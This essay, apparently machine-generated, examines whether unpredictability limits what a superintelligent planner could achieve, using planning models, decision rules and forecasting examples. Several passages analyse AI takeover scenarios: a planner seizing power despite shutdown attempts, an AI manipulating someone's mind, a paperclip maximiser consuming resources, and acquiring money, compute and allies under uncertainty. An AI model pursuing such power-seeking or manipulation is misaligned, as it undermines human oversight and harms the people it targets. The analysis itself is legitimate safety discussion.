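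Human working memory also seems to limit foresight. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six changes of state. In one of Klein's cases, a professor forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy. The professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange, and was fairly accurate. Less skilled experts named only two of these factors and did no mental simulation. The paper suggests that a machine able to track thousands of factors might do far better, since going from two to three seemed to help so much.

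A single success is weak evidence, and considering more factors helps only if the planner knows how they interact. Three factors form three pairs, but 1,000 factors form 499,500. The professor's main mistake was overestimating how fast unemployment would rise. It rose more slowly because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised, and a larger simulation would have needed evidence about how the government would behave. By August 2026, AI systems had matched superforecasters over periods of months, but none had reliably beaten market prices, so the gains from more processing may be modest in that field.

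*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* also cites a long study of exceptionally able young people. Even within the top 1%, the highest quarter earned more doctorates than the lowest quarter (32% against 20%) and more often held patents (7.5% against 3.8%). So the benefits of ability continue at least to the top of the human range. But Barak and Edelman already expect AI to excel at work like research and invention.

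A better reason to doubt that humans are near the limit is that predictability depends partly on the forecaster. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed modern theory and instruments. Anyone who thinks chaos will keep a superintelligence close to human level must believe that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. It is hard to see how anyone could know this, and it would imply that human progress is nearly over.

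Vanessa Kosoy made a different objection in the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that chaos destroys information in systems that keep returning to the same range of states, but wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into one. Barak replied that a simple rule captures the predictable trend and that the rest is mostly noise. Kosoy answered that slow processes set the conditions for fast ones, so a planner can start with the slow ones and fill in the details later.

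Saving for retirement fits both descriptions. Money that grows by 5% a year becomes 4.3 times as much in 30 years, and the saver doesn't have to forecast the return in any particular year. A long-range plan can therefore succeed without detailed long-range forecasts. But this plan is so simple that a superintelligence would gain little from its extra intelligence unless it could find a higher rate of growth.

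### Plans that avoid what nobody can predict

Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post thought it addressed the wrong question. People forecast the weather, but they also build houses that keep out whatever weather comes. One commenter wrote that a superintelligence asked for a plan would choose one that doesn't depend on unpredictable things. Another imagined an AI system equivalent to ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people working together at 100 times human speed. That system would be far more capable than humans, though not omniscient.

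The standard counter-reply is that acting well still requires prediction. *Betting the Spread on Inexorables*, an essay on long-term planning, says "you cannot plan better than you can predict". This is true of plans in the essay's sense, which are mostly fixed sequences of scheduled actions. *How Planning Helps*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes looser plans, which mainly focus trial and error so that the planner notices what works. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise rejects the idea of a master plan that covers every possibility. It predicts that a superintelligence would win as expert game players do, by responding to each new situation better and faster than its opponents.

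### A fixed plan and a revised plan of 20 steps

Suppose a project has 20 steps, and each has a 90% chance of going as the planner expects. If the planner fixes all 20 steps in advance and never looks at the results, the project succeeds only if every step goes as expected. The probability of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Now suppose the planner checks the result of each step and repeats any step that goes wrong, with time for 25 attempts in all. The project succeeds if the planner completes all 20 steps with no more than five failed attempts, which has a probability of 97%. To do as well with a fixed plan, the planner would have to be right about each step 99.8% of the time.

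The table compares this planner with a better one whose steps go as expected 99% of the time. In the last column, one surprise in ten is irreversible and ends the project.

| Chance that a step goes as expected | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Revised plan, some surprises irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 97% | 78% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.99% | 98% |

The example favors the fixed plan by assuming that the planner foresees the twentieth step as well as the first. In a chaotic system, the later steps would be much harder to foresee.

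Both planners can make up for poor foresight by revising their plans. The better planner's chance of success is 70 percentage points higher than the other's when plans are fixed, but only about three points higher when both planners revise them. This supports Barak and Edelman's view that people who can check and correct their work may do nearly as well as a planner with much better foresight.

In a race, however, a small advantage in each step matters a lot. If both planners revise their plans, can undo every surprise and make one attempt a day, the better one wins 83% of the time, ties 14% and loses 3%. If it also makes ten attempts for each one its rival makes, it will almost never lose. Whether a superintelligence's advantage matters may depend more on how often it competes directly with people and how quickly it can act than on how far ahead it can predict.

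Foresight becomes more valuable again when surprises are irreversible, and the gap between the two revised plans then grows to 20 points. A planner trying to seize power from people who would shut it down after one failed attempt would face many steps where a surprise could not be undone. Revision also works only if each step gives some sign of success or failure, which is not true of every long project.

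### Making the surroundings more predictable

A planner can sometimes avoid a difficult forecast by changing the system. Greenhouses and railway timetables are familiar ways of making part of the world predictable. A less familiar example is the double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another. It swings chaotically, but if it is stood upright and its pivot is shaken up and down fast enough, both rods stay up without anyone measuring or predicting their motion. For a single 20-centimetre pendulum, with a weight at the end of a light rod, moving the pivot 1 centimetre up and down about 32 times a second is enough.

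Such measures usually need continuing effort. The pendulum, for example, falls if the shaking stops. AI Impacts notes that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's post found this hopeful, because if an AI manipulating someone has to keep correcting its influence on their chaotic mind, a stay in the countryside, out of its reach, might be enough to clear that influence.

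Other people may also counteract the planner's small nudges. According to the same discussion, even less intelligent opponents can cancel them by checking on the system more often. If a nudge's effect doubles every day, it grows about a thousandfold in ten days, but if someone resets the system daily, it never more than doubles.

Opponents can make themselves unpredictable on purpose, too. Suppose a convoy can take either of two roads, and an attacker can block only one. If the driver chooses by tossing a coin that the attacker can't see, the convoy gets through half the time, however intelligent the attacker is. But an attacker that can block both roads doesn't need to predict the coin. Randomness can therefore protect people against a planner with better forecasts, unless the planner has prepared for every option they have.

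### Choosing without reliable odds

A planner that can neither calculate the odds nor change the system may still be able to choose well, because many decisions don't depend on the exact probability. Suppose a town doesn't know whether floods will become common. It can build no wall, a high wall, or a low wall that it can raise later. The table gives the total cost of each choice in millions, including flood damage.

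| Choice | Floods stay rare | Floods become common |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 |
| High wall | 40 | 40 |
| Low wall, raised if necessary | 15 | 55 |

Two decision rules do not use probabilities. The first is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case cost, which is the high wall, since it never costs more than 40. The second is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. Regret could reach 60 with no wall and 40 with the high wall, but with the low wall it is 15 in either case, so the low wall is the choice under this rule.

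If p is the probability that floods become common, the expected costs are 100p for no wall, 40 for the high wall and 15 + 40p for the low wall. The low wall is cheapest on average for any p between 25% and 62.5%. A planner who can establish only that p is between 30% and 60% therefore knows enough to choose the low wall, even though the exact probability may be too hard to compute.

Rough odds are not enough when the stakes are extreme. If a flood without a wall would cost 40 trillion instead of 100 million, the high wall would be better than no wall whenever p was above one in a million. Probabilities that small are the hardest to estimate and nearly impossible to check. The worst-case rule doesn't require them, but it does require a reliable bound on the worst case, and finding one is NP-hard for some systems, such as banking networks. So a superintelligence that switched from probabilities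 to robust choices might only replace one hard computation with another.

Another approach is to make many small bets. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this for choosing projects when nobody can verify a model of the future. Early-stage investors do the same, expecting most of their investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. Making many bets suits a planner who can survive many losses, but is dangerous if a single bad bet could cause a catastrophe.

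Lawrence favours waiting, which is worthwhile if the planner will learn something in the meantime. Suppose a project gains 100 if conditions are good and loses 100 if they are bad, and the planner can find out which by waiting a year at a cost of 10. If the probability of good conditions is 60%, acting now gains 20 on average. Waiting gains 50, because the planner goes ahead only if conditions are good. But if there is a 50% chance that a rival will take the opportunity first, the average gain from waiting falls to 20, the same as acting now. If the probability of good conditions is 90%, waiting is no better than acting now even without a rival. Lawrence accepts this kind of reasoning, noting that the right moment to decide depends on the time available and on the downsides of acting and of being wrong.

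Uncertainty doesn't always make an intelligent planner passive. Bostrom imagines a machine with the goal of making a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps using resources to make success slightly more likely. Lawrence objects that an intelligent system would not waste energy on such a doubtful gain. But whether the energy is wasted depends on the machine's goals. If it values only the paperclips and not the resources, even a one-in-a-trillion improvement in its chance of success is worth pursuing, and more accurate forecasts would not change that.

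Keeping options open can also mean doing more instead of less. Money, computing power and allies are useful in many futures, so a planner that can't tell which future is coming has a reason to acquire them now. This reason is weaker if acquiring them takes a lot of resources or provokes opposition. But it grows stronger as the future becomes less predictable, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Lawrence's argument.

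People deciding how to prepare for superintelligence face the same problem. Lawrence argues that doing a lot of regulatory work in advance makes little sense when nobody can say what will arrive or when. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that people would travel to the Moon, but he thought they would go by cannon, so detailed rules for cannon travel would have been useless. Inexpensive preparations that can be expanded later, like the low wall, don't require anyone to guess how superintelligence will be designed.
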